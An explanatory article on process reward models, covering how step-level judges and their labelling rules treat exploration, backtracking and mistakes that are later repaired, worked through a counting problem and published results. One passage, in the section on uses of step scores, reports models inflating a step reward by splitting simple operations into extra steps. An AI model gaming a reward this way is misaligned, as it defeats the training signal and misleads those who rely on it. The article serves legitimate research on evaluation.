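# Step-level judges and the penalty on exploration, backtracking and repaired mistakes

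## Step scores and mistakes that are later repaired

A step-level judge is a model that scores or labels each step of another model's work. That work may be written reasoning on a maths problem or the actions of an agent, a language model that calls tools such as a search engine or a file editor and reads the results. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including all its reasoning steps or all its actions and their results. Some step-level judges are ordinary language models given a prompt. Others are trained for the purpose and are usually called process reward models, or PRMs. The simpler alternative is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer or final state is right.

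*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argues for judging steps partly because an outcome reward doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong, and it also rewards attempts that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The team, working at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of maths solutions and trained a PRM on them. The PRM picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78% of test problems, more than either an outcome-trained scorer or a majority vote.

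*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach suits models that write short solutions. Such models seldom go back, so a mistake usually spoils the steps after it. Newer models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and carry on correctly. A judge that doesn't expect backtracking can misjudge these solutions in several ways, which have different causes.

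### What counts as a step

Researchers who score written reasoning step by step have to decide where each step ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Yang and colleagues thought that splitting at blank lines separated connected thoughts and produced too many pieces in long reasoning, so they had a language model redraw the boundaries. On problems from a 2024 American competition, their average solution has about 12,900 tokens (word fragments) in 26 steps, or roughly 500 tokens a step. A step that long can contain both a mistake and its correction, in which case a judge that gives the step a single score doesn't score the mistake separately.

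Agent trajectories have more natural step boundaries. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 agent trajectories with 8,509 human-labelled steps, counts each message from the agent, including any tool calls, as one step. The judge treats the tool's reply as evidence but does not score it separately.

### A counting problem and a coding task

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3? Suppose a model answers like this:

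1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. So the count is 50 + 33 = 83.
4. Check on 1 to 6: the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, which makes four, but the same method gives 3 + 2 = 5. It counts multiples of 6 twice.
5. There are 16 multiples of 6, so the count is 83 − 16 = 67.
6. The answer is 67.

The answer is right. Step 3 is a repaired mistake, meaning a wrong step whose error is detected and corrected later in the same trajectory. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) calls the step that detects an error an "error-detection step", the step that corrects it a "fixed step", and an ordinary step a "solution step". Here, step 4 is the error-detection step and step 5 is the fixed step.

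A coding agent fixing a bug might read a file that turns out to be irrelevant, edit the wrong function, run the test and see it fail, revert the edit, and then fix the right function. The revert is backtracking, which means abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point to try another. Reading the file is an exploratory step because the agent does it to gain information, and it makes no direct progress on the fix. Step 4 of the counting problem is also exploratory, since the question doesn't ask about the numbers from 1 to 6.

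The agent could repair its mistake because an edit to a file is easy to undo. Fan and colleagues stress that many tool actions are hard to undo, such as sending a mistaken email or deleting a file. An agent that sends the wrong email and then apologises has noticed its mistake, but the recipient still has the first email.

### What the scores are for

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of step scores into those when a model answers questions and those during training.

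The simplest way to use a step-level judge at answering time is to choose among finished attempts. In this method, called best-of-N, the model writes N solutions, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the answer. Ranking the attempts requires combining each one's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct, assuming the steps are independent.

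Some invented scores show how multiplication affects the counting problem. If the judge gives 0.95 to each of the five right steps and 0.05 to step 3, the product is about 0.04. A four-step attempt with a wrong answer ranks higher, at about 0.43, if its one bad step gets a doubtful 0.5 and the other three get 0.95. Yang and colleagues instead use the last step's score as the score of the attempt, which would give the repaired attempt 0.95 from the same judge. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score in place of the product, and found little difference (77.6% against 78.2% of problems solved). But under either rule a single low score gives the whole attempt a low score, so their comparison can't show how a more forgiving rule would perform.

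Step scores can also guide a search while the model is still writing the solution. In the version Yang and colleagues test, the model proposes N candidates for the next step, the judge picks the best, and the model continues from there. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible search that can return to an earlier promising point when the current path looks poor. In this setting, a low score for step 3 is harmless and probably useful, because no repair exists yet and it would be better to continue from another candidate for that step without the error. But a low score for step 4 would be harmful, because the search would drop the only continuation in which the model had noticed the error.

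The remaining use of step scores is as a reward in training, where they change what the model tends to do. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, describes a reward that gives 40% of its weight to step correctness and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. Models learned to inflate this reward by splitting simple operations into extra steps.

### Whether a step is right and whether it helps

A step score can answer either of two questions. Is this step correct? And does it help the attempt succeed? Zhang and colleagues draw the line most clearly. On their account a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a "value model" predicts whether the attempt will reach the right answer from here. In practice the one name covers both, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes before settling on correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) goes the other way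 and defines the quality of step t as

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

That formula has no term for whether step t is true. The change from one q to the next is a natural measure of what a step contributed. For the two examples, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Step | Is it correct? | What happens to the chance of success? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: count the multiples | Yes | Rises a little |
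| 3: 50 + 33 = 83 | No | Falls, though less if the model is good at catching slips |
| 4: check on 1 to 6 | Yes | Rises, though the step supplies no part of the count |
| 5: 83 − 16 = 67 | Yes | Rises |
| 6: state the answer | Yes | Barely moves |
| Agent reads an irrelevant file | Nothing false in it | Barely moves; one place fewer to look |
| Agent edits the wrong function | No | Falls until the agent finds out |

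The answers can differ in either direction. A wrong step can still leave a high chance of success. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) makes this point about labels that count a step as correct if any sampled continuation from it reaches the right answer, because the continuation may have fixed the error. If a model usually catches double counting, step 3 would be labelled correct for that reason.

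A correct step can also contribute nothing. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to call a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" only if it also moved towards the solution. The difference mattered because, in an early phase of labelling, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made almost no progress. When they scored solutions, though, they counted neutral as positive, so the score measured only correctness. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) divides correct steps more finely in its judge's prompt, into "useful", "mechanical" (routine algebra, for example) and "redundant".

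Under some definitions, the two questions always have the same answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and supplies two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. The counting problem violates the second axiom, since step 3 is wrong but the final answer, 67, is right. Keeping the axiom would mean calling step 3 correct because it occurs in a solution with the right answer, which seems a serious drawback.

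Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the same principle, that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. They concede in an appendix that this principle fails when a later step can correct an earlier one, and they propose scoring the current state of the argument with retracted claims removed. Step 5 retracts the claim that 83 numbers qualify, so the estimated probability of error should drop, and step 5 gets credit for the drop. They offer this as a conceptual extension; they trained their PRM on solutions without backtracking.

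### Three complaints about step-level judges

People who say that step-level judges punish self-correction may mean any of these:

- One repaired mistake makes the whole attempt count as failed.
- The judge marks the step that notices or repairs the mistake as wrong.
- The judge marks an exploratory step as wrong.

None of these lines includes a low mark for step 3 itself. Fifty plus thirty-three is 83, but 83 is not the count, so a judge of correctness is accurate when it marks the step down. A judge answering the other question may have grounds to let such a step pass. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward method for agents that operate a computer, describes human labels that count a step as an error only if it damaged the outcome or the agent went on to rely on what the step got wrong. By that standard, the coding agent's wrong edit counts as correct once reverted. A labeller who marks the edit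 wrong and one who marks it correct are both accurate about the edit, but they disagree about what the label is for.

The complaint about the whole attempt can hold even when every step label is accurate, as the multiplied scores above show, because the fault then lies in the rule that combines them. Successful attempts that contain mistakes are common enough to matter. Among the successful trajectories that Fan and colleagues collected, people labelled between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps as incorrect, depending on the task set. Those figures don't separate mistakes that the agent repaired from mistakes that happened to do no harm. The complaint has force only when the agent actually repaired the mistake, because a judge of reasoning is supposed to fail an attempt that reaches the right answer through flawed steps that are never fixed. Zhang and colleagues warn that models regularly produce such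 attempts.

The complaint about the repair concerns the step labels. Yang and colleagues trace it to the habit of treating everything after the first mistake as wrong, which would mark steps 4, 5 and 6 all as wrong. Even a more careful judge could mark step 5 down if it checks only whether the step builds on a mistake, because step 5 starts from 83, the output of the wrong step. But subtracting the 16 is what corrects the mistake. Scores can also be misread as verdicts on individual steps. Jia and colleagues' PRM estimates whether the trajectory *so far* contains an error, and by their definition that stays true once an error has occurred. A high error score after step 5 therefore doesn't mean that step 5 is wrong.

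Not every change of mind deserves credit. The *SCOPE-RL* prompt has a category called "reversion" for cases where a model abandons a correct path. If the model had first got 67 and then changed its answer to 83, its "wait, actually" would have been the mistake.

The complaint about exploration applies even when the trajectory contains no mistakes. The coding agent couldn't have known that the irrelevant file was irrelevant before opening it, but a judge limited to "right" and "wrong" has to choose one of them for that step. Fan and colleagues use three labels: +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task, 0 for one that is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 for one that is incorrect or harmful. They say they include the 0 to avoid penalizing agents for necessary information-seeking. Finding an earlier error and taking the right corrective action earns +1. An agent that repeats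 a failed action without changing its approach gets −1, even if it appears to be exploring.

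## How training labels treat the steps after a mistake

A PRM learns to recognise wrong steps from labelled examples, and whoever makes the labels has to decide how to label the steps that follow a mistake. In the counting problem, these are steps 4 to 6, half the solution. Step 4 exposes the double count, step 5 subtracts the 16 multiples of 6, and step 6 states the right answer. Common labelling rules treat these steps very differently, mostly for reasons unrelated to repairs.

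### Stopping at the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues published their human labels as the PRM800K dataset. It set the pattern for first-error labelling, the practice of labelling steps only up to the first mistake and either leaving out later steps or treating them as wrong.

The team gathered the labels in two phases. In the early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If every candidate was bad, they could write a step themselves. In the main phase, labellers read finished solutions, and the task ended at the first step they marked negative. On the counting problem, a labeller would have marked the first two steps right and the third wrong, then moved on without judging the check or the subtraction.

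A labeller would probably never have seen the counting problem. For the main phase, the team picked solutions that had wrong final answers but high scores from the current PRM, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer, so solutions that go wrong and recover were scarce in PRM800K regardless of where the labelling stopped.

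Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for ending the labels at the first mistake. First, this keeps the comparison with outcome labels straightforward. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the position of the mistake. Labeling later steps would have given step-level supervision a further advantage. Second, it keeps the labeling effort similar, since a person who can't check the final answer easily has to look for a first mistake anyway. These reasons are sensible for that experiment, but neither implies that the steps after a mistake are wrong.

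Other researchers labelled the steps after a mistake as incorrect. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first "significant error", then labelled the steps before it correct and the later ones incorrect. A significant error is a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or one that makes the right solution impossible to reach unless the model revises that step. This definition allows for a revision, but the labelling rule would mark the revision incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* also treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, although it acknowledges that a later step need not depend on everything before it.

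When labelling stops at the first mistake, a larger share of steps goes unlabelled in longer solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the error rate is the same at every step, the position of the first mistake follows a geometric distribution. With an invented error rate of 5% per step, about 12% of all steps in six-step solutions come after the first mistake and go unlabelled, compared with about 43% in 26-step solutions.

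The unlabelled steps in a short solution are also less interesting, because few short solutions recover from a mistake. Yang and colleagues note that a PRM for short solutions needed to recognise only two transitions, from right to right and from right to wrong. Models that reason at length also go from wrong to right, and PRM800K's main phase contains no labelled example of that transition.

Because of that gap, every labelled stretch of reasoning in the main-phase data that contains a mistake also ends with it. A PRM can therefore fit those labels by learning to judge either whether the current step is wrong or whether the solution so far contains a mistake. The difference hardly matters on short solutions. On the counting problem, a PRM that judges only the current step will probably pass step 5, while one that checks for any mistake so far will mark it down.

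First-error labelling doesn't penalise exploration as such. Lightman and colleagues print a solution to a problem that asks for an odd number t below 23 with a certain property in modular arithmetic. The solution tries a value that fails, tries another that gives t = 4, rejects 4 because it isn't odd, and ends at 17. Every statement is true, so there is no first error, and their PRM judged the whole chain correct. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows that a PRM trained on these labels can accept a failed guess that is openly acknowledged as a failure.

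### Finding the first mistake becomes the test

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a test for judges. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The judge must return the position of the earliest error, counting steps from 0, or −1 if there is none. The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

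Zheng and colleagues ignore later steps because it is unclear what "correct" means after a mistake, whereas Lightman and colleagues ignored them for reasons of experimental design. Suppose a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, and the following steps do valid algebra with x = 2. Zheng and colleagues call the correctness of such steps "ambiguous or debatable", so they ask only for the first error. Even the first error is hard to agree on. At least three experts labelled each solution, and when they disagreed the team added annotators until three agreed or five had tried. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. A test that also asked about every later step would presumably have lost more.

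The example with x = 2, though, is a case of building on a mistake. The step "83 − 16 = 67" is much more clearly right when the step before it has explained why 83 is too high. The solutions in ProcessBench gave little reason to consider this kind of repair. They came from twelve Qwen and Llama models and average between five and nine steps, depending on the problem set.

For the counting problem, the correct output on ProcessBench is 2, which refers to step 3 because steps are numbered from 0. A judge that then marks the check, the subtraction and the answer as wrong gets the same credit as one that marks all three as right. A high ProcessBench score therefore gives no evidence of how a judge treats repairs.

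The labels also can't tell us how many solutions in the test contain a repaired mistake. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found an error in 3.5% on the easiest problem set and 51.8% on the hardest. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach right answers through bad reasoning. That's probably true of many of these solutions, but a first-error label is the same whether the model later fixed the mistake or reached the right answer by luck.

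*LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It compares its verifier with the ProcessBench labels and finds that the two sometimes differ on what counts as an error. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. Across three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags that came before the human-labelled error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper attributes most of its gap on ProcessBench to this difference, but notes that this explanation hasn't been tested directly.

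### Prefix correctness

Jia and colleagues avoid the debatable question in another way. They label prefixes, where a prefix is the solution up to and including some step, and leave individual steps without labels. Writing y_t for the label of the first t steps,

y_t = 1 if those steps contain an error, and 0 if they don't.

It follows that

y_(t+1) ≥ y_t,

because adding a step can't remove an error from the text above it. The label of the whole solution is the largest of the y's, so one error anywhere makes the solution erroneous. They call this the weakest-link principle. The counting problem gets 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and no wording of step 5 could bring the label back to 0.

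This definition is consistent, and it is harmless for the solutions the paper considers. A footnote restricts the main text to sequential reasoning without self-correction, where an error carries through to later steps. The rule causes problems only when someone applies it to solutions that backtrack.

Jia and colleagues' training method has a second, less obvious problem with repaired mistakes. They have no labels for prefixes and train on final answers alone, treating a right answer as a sign that no prefix contains an error. The PRM gives each prefix an error probability p_t, and an average weighted in proportion to e^(p_t/α) combines these into one estimate for the whole solution. The constant α controls how strongly the highest probabilities dominate.

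Suppose the PRM scores the counting problem as the definition asks, giving an error probability of 0.05 to each of the first two prefixes and 0.9 to each of the other four (invented numbers). With α = 1, the paper's main setting, the weighted average is about 0.75. But the final answer is right, so the training target is 0, and training pushes the probabilities down. The push on each prefix is proportional to its weight, which is about 0.09 for each of the first two and 0.21 for each of the last four. It is therefore strongest on the four prefixes that the PRM had correctly scored as containing the mistake. This teaches the PRM to overlook the repaired mistake, even though the definition counts it against every later prefix.

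Jia and colleagues measured how much it hurts to train on flawed solutions labeled "correct". When they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with erroneous ones and kept the label, the average ProcessBench score fell only slightly, from 64.3 to 62.0. But on the two hardest ProcessBench sets, 32.2% and 51.8% of the solutions with right answers are flawed, so the experiment doesn't cover the worst case.

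Their appendix on backtracking formalizes the removal of retracted claims by representing the argument as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow runs from each node to any node the model derived from it. The graph contains an error if some node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it. Ordinary reasoning only adds nodes, so an error persists, as before. Backtracking can delete or change nodes, so the graph's label can return to 0.

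To score a solution this way, one would convert the text up to each step into its graph, write the graph out as a straight argument without detours, and give that argument to the PRM. If the error probability falls from one step to the next, the later step improved the argument. After step 5 of the counting problem, the rewritten argument would contain nothing false. It would be roughly that there are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, that their sum of 83 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, and that subtracting 16 leaves 67.

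Jia and colleagues say the PRM could "in principle" score such arguments, but they report no experiment with this procedure. The conversion seems to be the hard part, because the converter has to decide which claims the model has withdrawn, and step 4 doesn't explicitly withdraw the 83. The converter could miss the retraction and leave the error in place, or it could treat too many claims as withdrawn and delete a mistake that the model still relies on.

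### Letting a step restore the solution

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build the missing transition into the PRM itself. They criticise PRM800K for ending at the first error, and two later training methods, PQM and CRM, for treating the reasoning after it as still invalid. In their own method the argument is at each point either valid or burdened with an unresolved error. For each step the PRM estimates a "break" probability α_t, the chance that the step spoils a valid argument, and a "repair" probability β_t, the chance that it restores a spoiled one. If g_t is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, then

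g_t = g_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_(t−1)) × β_t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument is certainly valid after step 2 and that step 3 has a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the argument is valid then drops to 0.1. If step 4 changes nothing, and step 5 has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If every repair probability were set to zero, it would stay at 0.1 or lower for the rest of the solution, which is the rule of prefix correctness.

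The formula allows for repairs, but the PRM still has to learn to recognise them. Gan and colleagues take their step labels from PRM800K, which has almost no examples of repairs, so the PRM has to learn about them from a second set of solutions, labelled only by outcome. When a solution goes wrong but ends right, their equations show that the outcome label raises the repair probability of later steps and also lowers the break probability of the step that went wrong. The PRM can therefore fit the label either by treating a later step as a repair or by treating the mistaken step as sound. Only the human labels on other solutions, which teach the PRM what a mistake looks like, favour treating the later step as a repair. Gan and colleagues report an average gain of 5.6% over an existing PRM when the scores guide a search, but that compares whole systems and doesn't show how much the repair probability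 contributed.

### Monte Carlo labels and the excused mistake

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they cut the solution off after the step and have a language model write N fresh continuations. This is Monte Carlo labelling. It comes in two versions:

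- The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft label is the share of continuations that reach it.

They used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels, which fitted a standard language-model training pipeline. The method labelled about 440,000 solutions without anyone marking individual steps by hand. When the PRM selected from 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model, its selection was correct on 47.0% of a set of harder maths problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-trained scorer and 45.4% for majority voting.

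Step 3 of the counting problem can get a hard label of "right" if a single continuation repairs it, which is more likely when the continuing model is better at catching the mistake. The repair rates below are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Share of continuations that repair step 3 | Average soft label | Chance that the hard label is "right" (8 continuations) |
|---|---|---|
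| 2% | 0.02 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 94% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 99.9% |

Step 3 is the same in every row, but a better continuing model makes the mistake look better. First-error labelling can produce the opposite fault. Sampling more continuations doesn't help either, since at a repair rate of 10%, going from 8 to 64 raises the chance of a "right" label from 57% to 99.9%. Soft labels preserve more information. If continuations from step 2 succeed 95% of the time, a label of 0.60 for step 3 still shows a drop, but a PRM trained on soft labels is still taught to score step 3 as fairly good.

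Weak continuing models cause the opposite error. Step 2 is correct, but if a model reaches the right answer from it only 10% of the time, the same arithmetic gives it a 43% chance of being labeled "wrong". A correct step continued by a weak model can therefore get the same label as a wrong step continued by a decent one.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. They had two models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions by this method. The models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often in longer solutions. Generating eight continuations for each of about a million steps also took roughly 23,000 hours of computation on A100 processors.

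ProcessBench scores suggest that on short solutions, Monte Carlo labels tend to excuse mistakes. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd and tested it on the hardest ProcessBench set. It correctly passed 91.3% of the solutions without errors but located the first error in only 4.2% of the others. Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on PRM800K, and it scored an F1 of 44.3 on that set, against 8.1 for the model trained on Math-Shepherd. The two training sets differ in more than the labelling rule, so not all of the gap is due to Monte Carlo labelling. Still, one would expect a judge to pass nearly everything if its training labels call a step right whenever some continuation can still reach the correct answer.

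### The counting problem under each rule

Some labelling instructions judge each step by its own content, even after a mistake. Under the instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can be GOOD, OK or BAD, and a GOOD step can correct an earlier mistake. A step that leads in the wrong direction can also be GOOD if the approach was logical, so exploration need not be penalized. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, doesn't count an unchanged later step as an error merely because an earlier one was wrong. In its main experiments, though, a protocol with one wrong step counts as incorrect, even if the later steps are labelled correct.

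Yang and colleagues use two rules designed for long reasoning. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an uncorrected mistake counts as wrong, and under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right.

The table applies the rules to the second half of the example. Every rule labels steps 1 and 2 as correct, except Monte Carlo labelling when it uses a weak continuing model.

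| Labelling rule | Step 3: the count is 83 | Step 4: the check | Step 5: subtract 16 | Step 6: the answer is 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-error, later steps left out | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |
| First-error, later steps marked wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Prefix correctness | Contains an error | Contains an error | Contains an error | Contains an error |
| Graph without retracted claims (untested) | Contains an error | Depends on whether the check withdraws the 83 | No error | No error |
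| Break and repair | Invalid | Depends on whether exposing an error resolves it | Valid | Valid |
| Monte Carlo, hard label | Right if any continuation repairs it | Right, with a competent continuing model | Right | Right |
| Error propagation and cessation | Wrong | Right, on the natural reading | Right | Right |
| Each step on its own content | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Most of the rules label step 3, the double count, as a mistake, and a judge trained under them learns to do the same. The exceptions are Monte Carlo labelling and, in effect, the outcome-only training of Jia and colleagues, although the definition behind that training would count the step as a mistake.

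Step 4 is hard to label because it points out the mistake without building on it or fixing it. Under rules that score whether the argument is currently sound, a strict labeller will keep the score low until step 5, so the judge learns to give no credit for noticing an error until it is corrected. Judging the step by its content avoids this, but the labeller then has to know that the error is real. That may become clear only later, which is why some have tried labelling with later steps in view.

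The two forms of first-error labelling have different effects on how the judge scores step 5. If the labels stop at step 3, the judge has no training on repairs, and its score for the subtraction is extrapolated from other material. If the labels continue as "wrong", it learns from explicit examples that a valid correction is an error. Prefix correctness correctly teaches it that a mistake occurred somewhere earlier, but doesn't help it distinguish step 5 from a step that makes matters worse. Hard Monte Carlo labels correctly mark step 5 as "right", but if the continuing model is strong, they also mark steps 3 and 4 as "right", so a judge trained on them doesn't learn to score the repair higher than the mistake.

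## Tests on long chains of thought

First-error and Monte Carlo labels give reason to expect trouble with repaired mistakes, but how much trouble has to be tested. In the most direct test, Yang and colleagues built two sets of long solutions, all ending in the right answer. Every step in the error-free set is correct, while each solution in the reflection-based set contains wrong steps that the model later corrected. They gave both sets to three publicly available PRMs of about 7 billion parameters each and counted how many solutions each PRM judged correct.

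| PRM | Accepts, when no step is wrong | Accepts, when mistakes were repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

All three accept fewer of the repaired solutions. The drop is modest for the Qwen PRM and very large for the Math-Shepherd PRM, which rejects almost three quarters of them.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many solutions each set contains, so it's hard to say how precise these figures are. They also don't explain how they combined the step scores into one verdict, and the meaning of the table depends on that. If a solution passes only when every step passes, a PRM that scored each step accurately would reject the whole reflection-based set, and the 88% would mean that the Qwen PRM missed most of the mistakes. If only the last step's score counts, an accurate PRM would accept every solution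 in both sets, and the 27% is a clear failure.

Other results in the same paper suggest, though only indirectly, that the last step decides the verdict here too. It does so in the paper's best-of-N experiments. In the step-by-step test described next, the Skywork PRM passes only 35% of correct steps. A PRM that strict could hardly pass every step in 93% of the error-free solutions, unless those solutions were much easier to judge.

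Part of the drop could also be due to length rather than repairs. Solutions that go wrong and recover are probably longer, and Yang and colleagues don't mention matching the two sets for length or difficulty. If every step had to pass, a PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would accept about 82% of flawless ten-step solutions but only about 60% of flawless 25-step ones.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

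For the step-by-step test, Yang and colleagues had their own solution-writing model produce 800 solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, and from the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems. The labels came from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, combined with manual annotation. A right step is the positive class, so recall is the share of right steps that the PRM passes, and precision is the share of passed steps that are right.

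| PRM | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.351 | 0.936 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.376 | 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.972 | 0.634 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on PRM800K | 0.963 | 0.640 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on Math-Shepherd data | 0.994 | 0.613 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on their own labels | 0.806 | 0.850 |

The Skywork and Math-Shepherd PRMs reject more than 60% of correct steps. The Qwen PRM rejects hardly any, but more than a third of the steps it accepts are wrong. It may therefore do well on repaired solutions more because it accepts steps too readily than because it recognises repairs.

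The three lenient PRMs may not do much better than a judge that passes every step. Such a judge would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of steps in the test that are right. If the figures pool all the steps, the PRM with recall 0.994 and precision 0.613 passes wrong steps amounting to about 0.63π of the total. Only 1 − π of the steps are wrong, so π is at most about 0.61. At that ceiling, passing everything would give an F1 of 0.76, and the three lenient PRMs score between 0.758 and 0.768. If π is well below the ceiling, they are catching a fair number of wrong steps.

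The table includes two PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The public Math-Shepherd PRM passes 38% of right steps, and the one that Yang and colleagues trained passes 99%. So the labelling rule can't fully explain how strict or lenient a PRM is. The base model, the training details and where the pass mark is set presumably matter too.

The recall figures also cover all correct steps, including those before any mistake, and Yang and colleagues don't report recall for repairs alone. A PRM might give a correction a low score because it has learned to treat everything after a mistake as wrong, or because the step is unlike anything in its training data. They favour the second explanation as one of the main reasons the older PRMs do worse, because the solutions in their study have more steps, and longer ones, than those in the public datasets.

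A harsh PRM can still be useful for choosing among solutions. When each PRM picked one of 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the Math-Shepherd PRM's picks were right 77.8% of the time, the best result among the five PRMs that weren't trained on the new labels. Picking the best solution depends only on the order of the scores, so a PRM that gives low scores to nearly everything can reject most repaired solutions for falling below a pass mark and still rank them above wrong ones.

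### Labels that allow for recovery

Yang and colleagues designed error propagation and error cessation to supply the missing examples of reasoning that goes from wrong to right. Error propagation marks a step wrong if it builds on a mistake, and error cessation marks a step right if it recovers from one. The prompt for the labelling model adds that the final step is right if its answer matches the reference answer and wrong otherwise. The labelling model is given the reference answer, but the PRM trained on its labels is not.

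An 11-step solution in the paper's appendix illustrates the rules. The problem is to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed, given their distances and times.

- Step 5 calculates one runner's speed as 0.625, though 4 divided by 2.5 is 1.6. The label is 0.
- Step 6 ranks the runners using that figure. Its own comparison is consistent, but it builds on the mistake, so the label is 0.
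- Steps 7 and 8 each begin with "wait" and recheck the work. Both keep the wrong speed, and both get 0.
- Step 9 begins with "wait" again, notices that 4 divided by 2.5 can't be 0.625, and corrects the ranking. The label is 1, as it is for the two steps that confirm and state the answer.

First-error labelling would have used only the first five steps. Under the new rules, the PRM also gets three failed steps and three sound ones from the same solution. Two of the failed steps are rechecks that achieved nothing, and a PRM that rewarded every recheck would misjudge them.

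The prompt is a little stricter than the rule in the body of the paper. Under the prompt, any step after a mistake gets 0 if it neither introduces a new idea nor properly corrects the mistake. Read literally, that includes step 4 of the counting problem, which identifies the double count but doesn't fix it. The rule in the body would not fail step 4, because it fails only steps that build on the mistake. The difference may seldom matter when steps are several hundred tokens long, since a model usually notices and corrects an error within the same step, as in the runners example.

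Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million labelled samples, using problems from the MATH training set and from AIME contests between 1983 and 2023, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. Human reviewers checked how well different models applied the rules, counting a verdict as right only if its stated reason was also reasonable. They approved 96.3% of o1's verdicts, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed on a third of the steps even though its prompt included the rules and the right answer, so good rules aren't sufficient. The reviewers read the models' reasons as they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree.

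The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 0.828 on the step-by-step test. The solutions it picked from sets of 64 were correct on 81.6% of MATH500 problems, 3.8 points above the next best PRM. Its lead was only one point, 75.0% against 74.0%, when PRMs guided the search by choosing among eight candidates for each step. On the AIME, it tied with the Math-Shepherd PRM at 8 of 30 problems when picking from 64 solutions and led by one problem in guided search.

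Yang and colleagues' PRM also beat the Qwen PRM on AIME solutions from another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the PRMs ten candidate solutions per problem, at most two of them right. When they split the solutions at words that signal reflection, their PRM chose a right one for 53% of problems and the Qwen PRM for 37%. When they split at blank lines, the figures were 50% and 33%.

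The new PRM's lead is larger where the solutions contain more reflection. In choosing among 64 solutions, it beat the average of the five others by 0.4 points on easy grade-school problems, which had about 2.5 reflection words per solution, and by 8 points on the AIME, which had 12. Labels for repairs would produce this pattern if they help, but AIME solutions are also more than five times as long and the problems are far harder, so length or difficulty could also explain it.

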